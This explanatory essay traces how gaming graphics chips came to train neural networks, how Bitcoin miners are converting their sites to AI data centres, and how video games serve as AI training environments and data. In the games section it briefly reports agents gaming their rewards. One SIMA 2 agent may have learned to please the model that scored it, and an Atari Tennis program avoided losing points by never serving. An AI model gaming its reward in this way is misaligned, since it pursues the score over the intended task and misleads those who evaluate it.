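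Neural networks soon excelled at these tasks, so Buck chose the right fields. He didn't mention neural networks, though he had worked on them himself. At that time the best image-recognition programs used other techniques, such as support vector machines, which sort examples by finding a boundary between categories. If graphics chips had made those techniques much better, his forecast would have come true without neural networks.

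Other statements were so broad that any successful new use would have confirmed them. Buck told Beyond3D in 2007 that he hoped people would use CUDA to build "new apps and businesses that didn't exist before". Jensen Huang, the Nvidia co-founder who was then its chief executive, said in 2009 that graphics processors were "not just graphics chips anymore", according to a press release on TechPowerUp. These remarks do show that Nvidia was deliberately looking for uses. *Illinois and NVIDIA prepare students for parallel computing revolution* (Petersen, 2007) also shows this, describing a university course that Kirk helped to teach.

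Accounts from after 2012 make the move from graphics to deep learning sound more direct. By June 2013, Nvidia was advertising its chips for neural networks in *Researchers Deploy GPUs to Build World's Largest Artificial Neural Network*. Huang later presented the company's push into supercomputing as a natural next step for a maker of graphics chips, according to Business Today's *How Hard Can It Be To Move Into Supercomputing?*. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, writing in Computer Architecture Today, credit him with a bet on programmability that succeeded when AlexNet appeared. Nvidia did make such a bet, and Kirk was already boasting around 2008 that it "went out and built a machine" for parallel computing while its rival ATI had let it happen. But the bet was on general computing, and Nvidia had not emphasised deep learning, which became the winning use.

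### A match with many kinds of calculation

The case for predictability rests on the arithmetic. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, list four conditions under which a specialised chip beats an ordinary processor:

- The calculation divides into many parts that can run at once.
- Its steps are stable and arrive at regular intervals.
- It needs few trips to memory.
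- It tolerates numbers with fewer significant digits.

A large neural network that trains on batches of examples meets the first three. Researchers knew this well before 2012. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues used similar reasoning to choose neural networks over decision trees.

The fourth condition was less clear at the time because Steinkraus and colleagues had found 24-bit numbers too imprecise for training their neural networks. Someone applying the list in 2005 could have concluded that neural networks needed more precision than graphics did.

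The larger difficulty is that many other calculations also suit graphics chips. Thompson and Spanuth reproduce a table, compiled by Nvidia, of how much faster various programs ran on these chips. The gain was 5-fold for a plasma simulation and for a step in seismic processing, 34-fold for a program that simulates large biological molecules, and more than 35-fold for AlexNet. The neural network gained the most, but the table dates from 2017, when Nvidia had already spent several years improving its software for neural networks, and Nvidia sells the chips. In 2008, a search for calculations that suited the hardware would have produced a long list of candidates with no obvious winner.

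Customers were not sure what to do with CUDA either. Prytkova and Vannuccini note in *On the Basis of Brain* (2020) that programmers were not very enthusiastic about it in 2007. Nearly every computer had a graphics chip, but Thompson and Spanuth report that only the most sophisticated programmers, with the greatest need for speed, used them for anything but graphics.

### Why dedicated neural chips failed

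Engineers built several chips specially for neural networks in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, describes two of them, an analogue chip from 1991 and the later HiPNeT-1, as promising but short-lived. If neural networks suit parallel hardware so well, these specialised chips should have done even better than graphics processors. Hooker blames the cost of custom silicon, the lack of shared software and the absence of a consumer market. Testing an improved design meant paying for a new chip, and there were few buyers to share the cost.

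Thompson and Spanuth add that ordinary processors were improving too quickly. Suppose a special chip is *S* times as fast as an ordinary processor at the same price, and ordinary processors improve by a fraction *r* each year. If nobody improves the special chip, they catch up after this many years:

years = log *S* ÷ log(1 + *r*)

Between 2000 and 2004, the performance per dollar of ordinary processors rose 48% a year. At that rate, they would catch up with a specialized chip that had a tenfold advantage in about six years. They would erase a 2.5-fold advantage in little more than two years, and designing the chip might take that long. Since 2008 the gain has been below 10% a year. At 10%, a tenfold advantage would last 24 years. Most of the early neural chips had disappeared before 2000, but processors were also improving rapidly in the 1990s.

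Gaming chips avoided both problems because gamers paid for a faster generation every year or two. Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost of a specialised chip made with leading-edge technology at about $80 million by 2018. A maker that sold 10,000 of them would have to recover $8,000 from each. Nvidia had shipped roughly 50 million CUDA-capable chips when Kirk gave his talk, and the same sum spread over that many comes to $1.60 each. Nvidia's real costs were higher, since those 50 million included several designs. Neural network researchers could therefore use hardware whose development they could never have financed, which is the strongest reason to treat the case as an exaptation.

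Two other chips from the same years help separate the effect of gamers' money from the effect of suitable hardware. ClearSpeed Technology built highly parallel chips for calculation without a gaming business behind it, and shrank after three years because sales were low. The Cell processor had gamers' money, since Sony put it in the PlayStation 3 in 2006. IBM, Sony and Toshiba, which had developed it together, ended the line three years later, partly because it was hard to program. Nvidia had parallel hardware, a mass market and a language that scientists could learn. Two failures can't prove that all three were necessary, but they make it less likely that parallel hardware alone would have been enough.

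### The hardware lottery

Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are one of her main examples. Their central methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the matrix multiplications the networks required. In her account, the networks succeeded only after people repurposed graphics processors for "an entirely unimagined use case".

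It is fair to say that running neural networks on gaming cards was "entirely unimagined" by the cards' designers, but not by everyone. Two groups, one of which included Buck, were doing it by early 2004.

Hooker's definition also combines two claims: that neural networks suited the available chips, and that they did not win on merit. The first is well supported. The second is much harder to test because no rival method had cheap hardware that suited it equally well. Nobody knows, for example, how good decision trees would be after twenty years of work on chips designed for irregular memory access.

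Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg discuss a reply based on an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that the methods that best use growing computing power win in the end. On this view, neural networks won on merit because they kept improving with more data and larger machines. That advantage is real, but engineers have measured it mostly on machines that are best at multiplying matrices.

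Google's 2012 project showed that anyone who could afford a thousand machines could train large networks without graphics chips. The chips made the work cheap enough for a university, which probably brought the success of neural networks forward by some years. The evidence for this is better than the evidence for the larger claim that neural networks succeeded because of the chips.

A hardware lottery can also be predictable. Steinkraus and colleagues compared a method's arithmetic with a chip's specifications in advance. Hooker is concerned with what happens afterwards, when engineers specialise chips for the winning method and every other idea becomes more expensive to try. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives a current example. Hardware tuned for transformers, the networks behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect models that write by gradually refining a whole text at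 once, even if these would be better in the long run.

### Google's TPU

In 2013, Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its neural networks would need twice the data-centre capacity it had. The company decided to design its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Experts put the fixed cost in the tens of millions of dollars.

Prytkova and Vannuccini explain that the TPU has a grid of identical units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Data enters at the edge of the grid and passes from unit to unit without returning to memory after each step. This makes the chip faster and more energy-efficient than a graphics processor at the multiplications in a neural network, but much less flexible. Google claimed that the performance gain equalled seven years of normal progress in chips.

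The TPU is plainly an adaptation, similar in purpose to the neural chips that failed in the 1990s. The market had changed since then. Google was its own customer and could estimate its demand before paying for the design, and ordinary processors were no longer improving fast enough to overtake the chip within a few years.

The TPU also shows how a company behaves when it expects neural networks to justify special hardware. Nvidia, by contrast, offered CUDA for seven years before it released a neural network library in 2014, and it added tensor cores three years later. If its managers had expected neural networks to become their main business, they would probably have moved sooner. But they may have been content to let customers experiment first at their own expense, so the delay is only suggestive.

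Thompson and Spanuth expected chips like the TPU to split computing into a fast lane, for applications with enough demand to justify their own hardware, and a slow lane for everything else. Prytkova and Vannuccini thought a single flexible platform was also possible, because buyers value being able to run many kinds of software. Nvidia's chips combine specialization and flexibility, with units made for neural networks inside a processor that people can still program for other work.

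### New uses for tensor cores

That flexibility has given tensor cores a second use. Scientific arithmetic is a better candidate than games, which don't count because tensor cores run neural networks there too. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, but tensor cores are fastest with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

Programmers get round this by cutting long numbers into short pieces. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 with a machine that can handle only two digits at a time, split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

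1. Multiply every piece of one number by every piece of the other: 12 × 56 = 672, 12 × 78 = 936, 34 × 56 = 1,904 and 34 × 78 = 2,652.
2. Put each product in its proper place and add: 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652.

The same procedure works for whole matrices. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so it needs at least eight seven-bit pieces, and multiplying two matrices can take up to 64 low-precision matrix multiplications. Programs skip those whose products are too small to affect the answer. The procedure saves time only if the tensor cores are many times faster than the chip's 64-bit units.

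Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2012, five years before the first tensor cores. Hiroyuki Ootomo, Ozaki and Rio Yokota later ran it on the tensor cores of Nvidia's consumer cards, where it was faster than Nvidia's own 64-bit routine. That routine was easy to beat because those cards have very few 64-bit units, but in 2025 Nvidia added similar emulation to its matrix library.

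Using tensor cores for 64-bit arithmetic is an exaptation by the three-part test. Nvidia shaped them for neural networks, advertised them for that purpose, and had not altered them for the new use when researchers first tried it. The use would not be an exaptation on any later chip that Nvidia designs to emulate 64-bit arithmetic. It would also not be one if the use were described simply as multiplying matrices, which tensor cores have always done.

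### What was predictable?

By 2005, researchers had shown that a graphics chip could train a neural network, and they had good reasons to expect later chips to do it better. Steinkraus and colleagues predicted that those chips would be faster and easier to program, so to that extent the fit was predictable.

Nobody could tell from a chip's specifications whether neural networks would be worth the effort. That also depended on whether large networks kept improving as they grew, and whether somebody collected enough labelled examples to train them. Work on ImageNet, the collection used to train AlexNet, began only in 2007. In its early statements, Nvidia never ranked neural networks above seismic surveys or finance as a reason to buy its chips. A company that names a dozen promising uses will often include a successful one, or something close to it, so Buck's remarks about vision and speech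 deserve some credit, but less than if he had made only one forecast.

Nvidia didn't forecast the move to deep learning, but others might have been able to. A few researchers had worked on neural networks for decades because they expected them to succeed, though most of their colleagues disagreed. The evidence in their favour also grew before 2012. Raina's team showed in 2009 that graphics chips made much larger networks practical, and Cireşan's group used the chips to win a traffic-sign contest in 2011. By then, an observer had good reason to expect neural networks to do well at recognising images, but would have needed many more guesses to predict that they would bring in most of Nvidia's revenue.

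## What is reused when a cryptocurrency miner turns to AI?

Some of the graphics processors that Nvidia sells for AI now run at sites originally built for cryptocurrency mining. The mining companies own chips, buildings and electricity supplies, and AI firms want some of these far more than others. A converted mine may keep its computers, or it may keep little except its power line.

Mining is a guessing contest that decides who adds the next batch of transactions to a cryptocurrency's shared record. In Bitcoin, a computer combines the batch with a trial number, scrambles the result with a fixed formula called SHA-256 and checks whether the output falls below a target. If it doesn't, the computer tries another number. Somebody wins about every ten minutes and receives new bitcoins and fees. The network adjusts the target to keep that pace, so a faster computer earns its owner a larger share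 of the rewards without increasing the number of bitcoins produced overall.

### The parts of a mining company

| Part | Can AI work use it? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin chips | No | The owner sells or scraps them |
| Graphics cards that mined Ethereum | For small jobs | Better computers and faster connections around them |
| Grid connection and power contracts | Yes | Backup power |
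| Land | Yes | Fibre links and often new buildings |
| Mining halls | Sometimes | Stronger wiring, cleaner air, network cables |
| Cooling | Rarely for the newest chips | Liquid cooling in place of fans |
| Staff | Partly | More network and software engineers |
| Finance | Partly | Long customer contracts that lenders will accept |

Bitcoin miners use chips that compute only SHA-256, because these make far more guesses per unit of electricity than a graphics processor. SHA-256 works by adding and rearranging bits, so the chips have no circuits for multiplying inputs by weights and cannot be reprogrammed to run a neural network.

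AI companies want a miner's power supply most, since a new large grid connection can take years. In 2026 the data-centre developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a major stake in the Bitcoin miner Genesis Digital Assets and planned to convert its sites, as Amir (2026) reports in *Cracks in the crypto world?* However, mines often lack backup generators. A power cut only stops a mine from making new guesses, but a training run also loses all its work since the last saved copy.

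Cooling limits which chips can go into an old mining hall. IREN's *Prince George* page lists 50 megawatts (MW) of power, air cooling and up to 70 kilowatts per rack at one of the Bitcoin miner's Canadian sites. Nvidia's racks of 72 graphics processors each need liquid cooling and well over 100 kilowatts. IREN built new halls for these racks on its mining site at Childress, Texas. It broke ground on the first, Horizon 1, in June 2025 and delivered it to Microsoft in August 2026.

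IREN also needed people and software it didn't have. According to IREN (2026), its headcount nearly tripled in the year to June, and it bought the cloud software company Mirantis.

### What a megawatt costs and earns

The chips cost much more than the building around them. IREN expects recent three-year contracts to bring in over $20 million per megawatt and to repay the cost of the chips and related equipment in about two years. These figures are consistent only if the $20 million is yearly revenue. IREN's AI business keeps 86% of its revenue after direct costs, or about $17 million per megawatt each year. Two years of that income would cover roughly $34 million of equipment per megawatt.

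Building costs are harder to work out from company accounts. Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that now leases space to AI companies, spent $985 million on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 and began billing for another 90 MW (Core Scientific, 2026). That is about $11 million per megawatt, but it is only a rough guide because the spending includes land and unfinished sites, and the company had paid for much of the newly billed space earlier.

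Revenue per megawatt helps explain why miners are turning to AI. The mining figures below assume that IREN's machines use 15 joules per trillion guesses, which is about right for recent models. At that rate, IREN needed about 680 MW to make the 45.3 billion billion guesses a second it averaged in the third quarter of 2025.

| Use of one megawatt | Approximate revenue per year | Who buys the computers |
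|---|---|---|
| Mining Bitcoin (IREN, third quarter of 2025) | $1.4 million | IREN |
| Mining Bitcoin (IREN, third quarter of 2026) | $0.8 million | IREN |
| Leasing space (Core Scientific, third quarter of 2026) | $1.4 million | The tenant |
| Renting out graphics processors (IREN's recent contracts) | Over $20 million | IREN |

A miner also pays for electricity out of its revenue. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, running a megawatt all year costs about $440,000, half of what a megawatt of mining earned in 2026. Tenants of AI data centres usually pay their own electricity bills and sign leases that last many years. Renting out graphics processors earns far more than mining or leasing to tenants, but the owner must buy the chips and bear the risk that they lose value.

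### From Ethereum cards to CoreWeave

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used a different contest that suited graphics cards. Each guess required 64 reads of 128 bytes each, 8,192 bytes in total, from a file of several gigabytes. A gaming card that can read 760 billion bytes a second can therefore make at most about 93 million guesses a second, however fast it does arithmetic. Ethereum's designers chose this memory-heavy calculation partly so that specialised chips would gain little over ordinary cards.

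Three commodities traders started mining Ethereum in 2017 under the name Atlantic Crypto. When cryptocurrency prices crashed, they bought more graphics cards cheaply. In 2019 they renamed the company CoreWeave and began renting out computing power for visual effects and machine learning.

Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022. Since then, people who lock up some of their coins as a deposit have taken turns adding transactions, and guessing earns nothing. Ethereum's miners could switch to smaller cryptocurrencies, but these paid out far too little to support so many cards, and many owners sold theirs to gamers. (Nvidia had earlier slowed some gaming cards at this calculation to keep them for gamers.)

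The cards could run neural networks, but mining rigs were poorly suited to training large ones. Miners often connected each card to the computer through a single data lane, because a card working on its own guesses has little to send. Cards that train one network together must constantly exchange their weight adjustments. Adjustments for a billion weights, at two bytes each, take about two seconds to send over one lane and an eighth of a second over the usual sixteen. Many gaming cards also had only 8 to 12 GB of memory.

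CoreWeave's advantage was having found cloud customers before mining ended. It then grew by buying data-centre chips, and reported more than 250,000 graphics processors in its 2025 share prospectus. The old gaming cards gave the founders a start in the business and some experience of running many chips at once, but contributed very little to that capacity.

### Core Scientific, IREN and Hut 8

CoreWeave later became Core Scientific's first large AI tenant. They signed a small agreement in March 2024 and a much larger one that June (Ng, 2026, *Core Scientific to quit Bitcoin mining by year-end as AI business surges*). At the time, Core Scientific presented AI as an addition to mining and emphasised that it would preserve its mining capacity. It now expects to finish winding down mining in the fourth quarter of 2026.

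IREN kept more of the business for itself by buying graphics processors and renting them out. The Block's *IREN's bitcoin mining revenue drops 58% as firm plans full exit* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company aims to largely complete its move away from mining by 31 December 2026, with a little mining continuing through 2027.

| Revenue, in millions of dollars | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
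|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific: leasing space | 15.0 | 215.4 |
| Core Scientific: its own mining | 57.4 | 12.3 |
| Core Scientific: hosting other miners | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| IREN: AI cloud | 7 | 200 |
| IREN: mining | 233 | 28 |

Core Scientific's total nearly tripled, but IREN's fell by 5% because its mining shrank before the new halls were ready. IREN mined 402 bitcoins, down from 2,039. Its mining revenue per bitcoin also fell, from about $114,000 to $70,000, so a lower bitcoin price added to the effect of switching machines off.

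At the end of September, Core Scientific was billing for 485 MW. IREN had 93 MW of computing equipment in operation, up from 41 MW three months earlier, according to *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

Hut 8 separated its mining machines from the rest of its business more sharply than either. In 2025 it moved nearly all of them into a new company, American Bitcoin, in return for a majority stake. That December, it signed a 15-year lease worth $7 billion with the cloud company Fluidstack for 245 MW at River Bend in Louisiana, and Google agreed to back the payments. River Bend was a new development rather than a converted mine, so Hut 8 was reusing its skill at finding power and land.

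Many of their competitors are making similar moves. Protos (2026) lists Applied Digital, TeraWulf, Ionic Digital and Keel Infrastructure (formerly Bitfarms) among the companies leaving mining or scaling it back.

### Write-downs, debts and large tenants

IREN wrote down $638.8 million of assets in the year to June 2026, mainly mining hardware it was retiring. This was more than the $578.2 million it earned from mining that year. But the machines had used about 680 MW, so the loss was less than $1 million per megawatt, compared with $34 million per megawatt for new AI equipment.

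Core Scientific wrote down $266.5 million of mining assets in the first quarter of 2026. It blamed weak Bitcoin prices, low mining income and falling prices for used machines, so AI wasn't the only cause. It lost another $41.9 million by ending an agreement to buy mining equipment.

Core Scientific's revenue exceeded its direct costs by $123 million in the third quarter, compared with $4 million a year earlier. This is a better sign that the conversion has paid off than the company's $1.18 billion profit for the quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Core Scientific's AI Business Now Accounts For 92% Of Its Total Revenue* (2026) attributes $1.03 billion of that profit to a change in the value of warrants, which give holders the right to buy shares.

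Tenants can pay for much of the conversion. Core Scientific (2025) reported that its tenant CoreWeave funded $196.4 million of Core Scientific's $244.5 million in capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. A tenant's credit also affects what lenders charge the miner. IREN borrowed at 6% for chips that serve Microsoft, but at 9% for an expansion aimed at customers with weaker credit.

The disadvantage is dependence on a few customers. CoreWeave is due to take 590 MW from Core Scientific by early 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Reports Q4 2025 Net Income of $216 Million* (2026). The chip company AMD has agreed to lease about 530 MW more. Together they account for practically all of the 1,100 MW that Core Scientific had leased out by the end of July (Core Scientific, 2026). At IREN, Microsoft accounts for 47% of the remaining contracted revenue and Nvidia for 17%. Nvidia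 also supplies IREN's chips, so weaker demand for AI could hurt IREN's supplier and customers at the same time.

One large customer can also delay a project. IREN had planned to reach $4 billion of annualised AI revenue by the end of 2026, but now expects to reach it in January or February 2027. *IREN-Aktie springt zweistellig hoch* (2026), a German report on its results, attributes the delay to a design change that Microsoft requested and to suppliers' delivery times. IREN's net debt rose from $216 million to about $4.4 billion in a single quarter, and it still has to raise $6 billion of the $15 billion it plans to spend by the end of June 2027.

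Hyperscale Data, a smaller miner, has less room for delay. It sold about 1,113 bitcoins for $74 million to help pay for turning its Michigan mine into an AI data centre, according to CryptoPotato's *From Bitcoin to AI*. It needs another $74.8 million by March 2027. At the end of September, it had $17 million of unrestricted cash and $231 million of liabilities due within a year. Its AI contract could bring in $1.2 billion, but only if the customer extends the initial ten-year agreement twice.

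### Exaptation or a valuable power line?

By the three-part test, the gaming card was an exaptation for mining Ethereum. Manufacturers had designed it for games, and people mined with it before anyone redesigned it for that purpose. Ethereum's designers contributed to the fit by choosing a calculation that suited the card. Moving such cards from mining to AI was not a second exaptation, because researchers had trained neural networks on gaming cards years before Ethereum started in 2015.

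A Bitcoin chip can't be reused for AI. Its designers gave up every other use to make it efficient at mining, so its value depends entirely on mining.

Mining halls are a less clear case. An air-cooled hall could qualify if it ran graphics processors before any rebuilding and its designers hadn't planned for them. IREN's co-chief executive Daniel Roberts said in August 2026 that the company "was built for this moment". If he meant that IREN designed its halls with AI in mind, they would not qualify, but he was speaking eight years after the company's launch, when AI had already become its main business. Horizon 1 doesn't qualify in any case, because IREN built it for AI.

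The most valuable part that is reused is the grid connection, which supplies electricity to AI hardware just as it did to mining machines. Because its function hasn't changed, this is better described as a transfer than an exaptation, like the box girder's move from ships to the Britannia Bridge. A Bitcoin miner that turns to AI is therefore mostly redeploying a scarce asset. As in exaptation, though, luck played a part, because many owners had secured large power supplies for mining before AI companies were short of them.

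### How much AI capacity comes from miners?

Adding up companies' own figures doesn't give a reliable share. IREN, for example, reports 93 MW in operation, 0.8 GW under construction, over 5 GW of secured power and more than 35 GW of speculative projects. Its contribution varies almost 400-fold depending on which figure one uses.

Counting only capacity that has started operating gives a lower estimate. IREN and Core Scientific together added 142 MW in the third quarter of 2026. At $34 million per megawatt, the equipment for that capacity would cost about $4.8 billion, or between 4% and 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for roughly the same quarter. This only indicates the scale, because customers had ordered much of the equipment earlier and some AI capacity uses other companies' chips. Including other former miners would raise the share, and leaving out new buildings such as Horizon 1 would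 lower it.

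## How did video games become training environments and data for AI?

Gamers' spending paid for the chips that later trained neural networks, and researchers have also used the games themselves to train AI systems. These systems practise in the games, learn to recognise objects from in-game images and imitate recordings of human players.

Most systems that practise in games use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. At each step, the program observes the state of the game, picks one of the permitted actions and receives a number, the reward. It adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible, usually with distant rewards counting for less:

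total = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for 37% of its value. A game that goes several minutes without a reward therefore gives the program very little to learn from.

A video game has a screen that shows its state, a controller that defines the actions, and often a score that can serve as the reward. A program can replay the game thousands of times for the cost of the electricity, without breaking anything when it fails. Vincent Mitchell of the AI company General Intuition pointed out in ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* that nobody can teach a car to avoid collisions by repeatedly driving it into a wall.

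### Learning from a score

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, connected learning programs to games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The program receives a screen of 160 × 210 pixels and has 18 actions (nine joystick positions, with or without the button). Its reward is usually the change in the score. The software imitates the console at up to 6,000 frames a second, 100 times normal speed, so 5,000 five-minute games take little more than four hours, plus the program's own computing time.

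The software can also save a game and return to that moment, which nobody can do with a real car. One program used this to simulate possible sequences of moves before choosing each one, and averaged 290,700 points in *Asterix*. The best learning program, which couldn't rewind, averaged 987. But looking ahead took about 15 seconds per move.

Bellemare and colleagues tuned their learning programs on five games and tested them on 50 others. Learning beat simple strategies, such as pressing buttons at random, in 40 of the 55 games. In some of the rest, the score was a poor guide to playing well. In *Tennis*, for example, a program can avoid losing points by never serving.

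Those programs relied on human-designed descriptions of the screen. In 2015, the Google-owned company DeepMind replaced these descriptions with a convolutional network that learned from the pixels. The same design and settings worked across 49 Atari games, and in 29 of them the program reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. It still had to learn each game separately, from about 38 days of play.

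Researchers then moved to games with hidden information and much longer matches. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game *StarCraft II* by imitating recorded human matches and then playing against versions of itself. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active players. That April, OpenAI's program for *Dota 2*, a game between teams of five, beat the world champions after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game over ten months of training. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) argue in *NitroGen* that such agents are narrow, expensive to train, and dependent on special simulators that most games don't have.

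### Agents that play many games

*Minecraft* and similar open-world games have no score that measures progress, so researchers have to define success themselves. The SIMA Team (2025) defined it in *SIMA 2* for a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions such as "Gather wood". Software checked some tasks, for example by reading messages on the screen. For others, five people judged a video of each attempt.

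SIMA 2 is a small version of Google's Gemini model, trained further in seven commercial games and three research environments. It sees the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse. In the games it trained on, its success rate was about twice its predecessor's and close to that of experienced players. Gemini models without this training completed only 3% to 7% of the tasks that software could check, so knowledge from text and pictures wasn't enough to play well.

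The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games left out of its training. In *Minecraft*, it completed tasks from 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor completed tasks from two. People new to the game succeeded about 19% of the time on their first attempts at a sample of these tasks. The team warns against comparing people and agents directly, because people tended to run out of time, whereas agents explored badly. *Minecraft* was not entirely new to SIMA 2, because Gemini already contained a good deal of information about the game.

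In the other game, *ASKA*, SIMA 2 improved without human demonstrations. A Gemini model scored its attempts out of 100, and the agent trained on the results. At first it passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and by the end it passed all of them. But the same model scored both the training and the outcome, so the agent may partly have learned how to get high scores from that model. A second experiment is more convincing. After practising tasks that another Gemini model had set, the agent got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 when following human instructions, and built a shelter within an hour.

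In October 2026, DeepMind researchers reported that four agents had finished *Minecraft* by killing its final monster, the Ender Dragon. The agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a general model not built for the game. According to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), the run took 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* puts the cost at $810 or $1,620, depending on the price plan.

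These agents wrote code for a library that describes the surroundings as structured data, so they didn't have to read the screen or use a mouse. CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana* adds that the game was set to easy and that the researchers documented only one run. *Minecraft* tested the agents' planning and teamwork here, and they did not need it as a training environment.

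### Street scenes from Grand Theft Auto

A self-driving car has to tell road from pavement and pedestrians from lamp posts. To train a network to do this, people label every pixel in many street photographs. Labeling one image took about an hour for CamVid, a collection filmed in Cambridge, England, and 90 minutes for Cityscapes, a larger collection.

Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016), in *Playing for Data*, got labelled scenes from *Grand Theft Auto V* without altering the game or seeing its source code. To draw a frame, the game sends meshes, textures and shaders to the graphics chip. The researchers intercepted this traffic and drew each frame a second time with their own shader, which recorded the mesh, texture and shader used for each pixel. Pixels that share all three almost always show the same kind of object, so once a person had labelled one patch of them "car", the program could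 label every matching patch in the other frames.

Labelling 24,966 frames took 49 hours, or seven seconds each. Richter and colleagues then trained networks on different mixtures of images and tested them on real photographs from CamVid. For each kind of object, they divided the number of pixels the network labelled correctly by the number that the network or a person had given that label. The table shows the average as a percentage.

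| Training images | Accuracy on real streets |
|---|---|
| Game images only | 43.6 |
| All 367 real images | 65.0 |
| A quarter of the real images, plus game images | 63.9 |
| A third of the real images, plus game images | 65.2 |
| All the real images, plus game images | 68.9 |

Training on game images and a third of the real labels gave the same accuracy as training on all the real labels. At an hour per photograph, that saves about 245 hours of labelling, five times as long as it took to label the game images. On KITTI, another set of street photographs, adding game images raised the overall score from 59 to 61.6. Accuracy rose from 1 to 30 on pedestrians and fell from 28 to 23 on cyclists, but these figures for single classes are unreliable because there were only 46 test images.

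*Unlimited Road-scene Synthetic Annotation (URSA) Dataset* (2018) describes a different method, which uses tools made by players who modify the game. The method replaces surface textures with solid colours, one for each class of object, so after some initial work the game can produce any number of labelled frames. Researchers also kept using the original images, and *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists several recent methods tried on them.

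### Simulators and the reality gap

To learn to drive, a program has to act and see what happens, which it can't do with labelled pictures alone. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator from 2017, lets a program do this in towns with traffic and changing weather. Its developers built it on Unreal Engine, software that many games use for graphics and motion. Unlike *Grand Theft Auto*, it lets researchers repeat the same situation as often as they like.

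Simulators for training robots need accurate physics more than attractive graphics. Researchers often use MuJoCo, a physics engine for robotics and control, or PyBullet, whose creators describe it as physics simulation for games, robotics and machine learning. Nvidia's Isaac Gym and its successor, Isaac Lab, run thousands of simulated robots at once on a graphics processor.

A system that works in a simulator may fail outside it, and researchers call this loss of performance the simulation-to-reality gap. One way to measure it is to train one system on simulated data and another on real data, then test both on real data. In Richter and colleagues' experiment, the system trained on real data scored 65.0% and the one trained on game data scored 43.6%, a gap of 21.4 percentage points. Some of that gap probably comes from differences between cities rather than from the graphics. The game's city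 imitates Los Angeles, and even a network trained on photographs of the real Los Angeles would do worse in Cambridge than one trained on photographs of Cambridge.

Researchers can also measure the loss by how much real data it takes to make up for it. In the same experiment, a network trained on the game images and about 120 real photographs matched one trained only on the full set of 367 photographs. For a robot, researchers can compare success rates in the simulator and on the machine. Friction, motor delays and the way soft objects bend are all hard to simulate, so researchers often vary such properties at random during training. This makes the robot more likely to cope with the conditions it meets in the real world.

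### Recordings of people playing

A video of a game shows what happened but usually not which buttons the player pressed. For its 2022 project Video PreTraining, OpenAI paid people to play *Minecraft* while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. It used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than choosing what to do next, because the later frames show the action's result. The network then labelled 70,000 hours of online video, and another network learned to play from the labelled video.

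Magne and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, collected 71,000 hours of video in which players display a picture of their controller that lights up as they press its buttons. This habit began mainly among people who try to finish games as fast as possible. A network read the buttons from the picture correctly in 96% of frames, but was less accurate with the joysticks. The researchers kept 40,000 hours to train a new network, NitroGen, because a network trained on all the video learned to do nothing too often. They also blanked out the controller picture so that NitroGen couldn't copy the button presses from it.

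To test whether this experience carried over, the researchers left one game out and then trained NitroGen on a limited amount of play from it. NitroGen's success rate was on average 10% higher in one game and 25% higher in another than that of a network that learned the game from scratch. The widely quoted 52% is the relative gain for combat in the second game, using 30 hours of recordings. A gain of that size would raise a success rate of 25% to 38%. For tasks specific to that game, the gain was only 5%. NitroGen also can't plan, because it reacts to a single frame at a time.

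General Intuition has access to far more material through its sister company Medal, which lets players save and share clips. Medal has more than 17 million monthly active players and nearly three billion uploads a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). If the average clip lasted 30 seconds, a year's uploads would total 25 million hours, about 600 times NitroGen's data. However, players tend to save unusual moments, so the clips are not a representative sample of play.

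| Project | Recordings | Evidence outside games |
|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining | 70,000 hours of *Minecraft* | None |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours from over 1,000 games | None |
| General Intuition's agent | Clips from Medal | Company demonstration with a robot |

Blasting News' *General Intuition raccoglie 320 milioni* (2026) reports that the model controlling the four-legged robot in the last row learned from games and needed only eight minutes of real data to adapt. This is the most direct sign that recorded play can help a physical machine, but it is a company's account of its own demonstration. The evidence would be stronger with a success rate and a comparison with a robot whose model had the same eight minutes of data but no training on games.

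### Worlds made to order

A world model is a neural network that replaces the game by predicting each new frame from the earlier ones and the user's latest action. General Intuition and the French laboratory Kyutai trained a world model called MIRA on 10,000 hours of the car-football game *Rocket League*. It simulates a four-player match at 20 frames a second.

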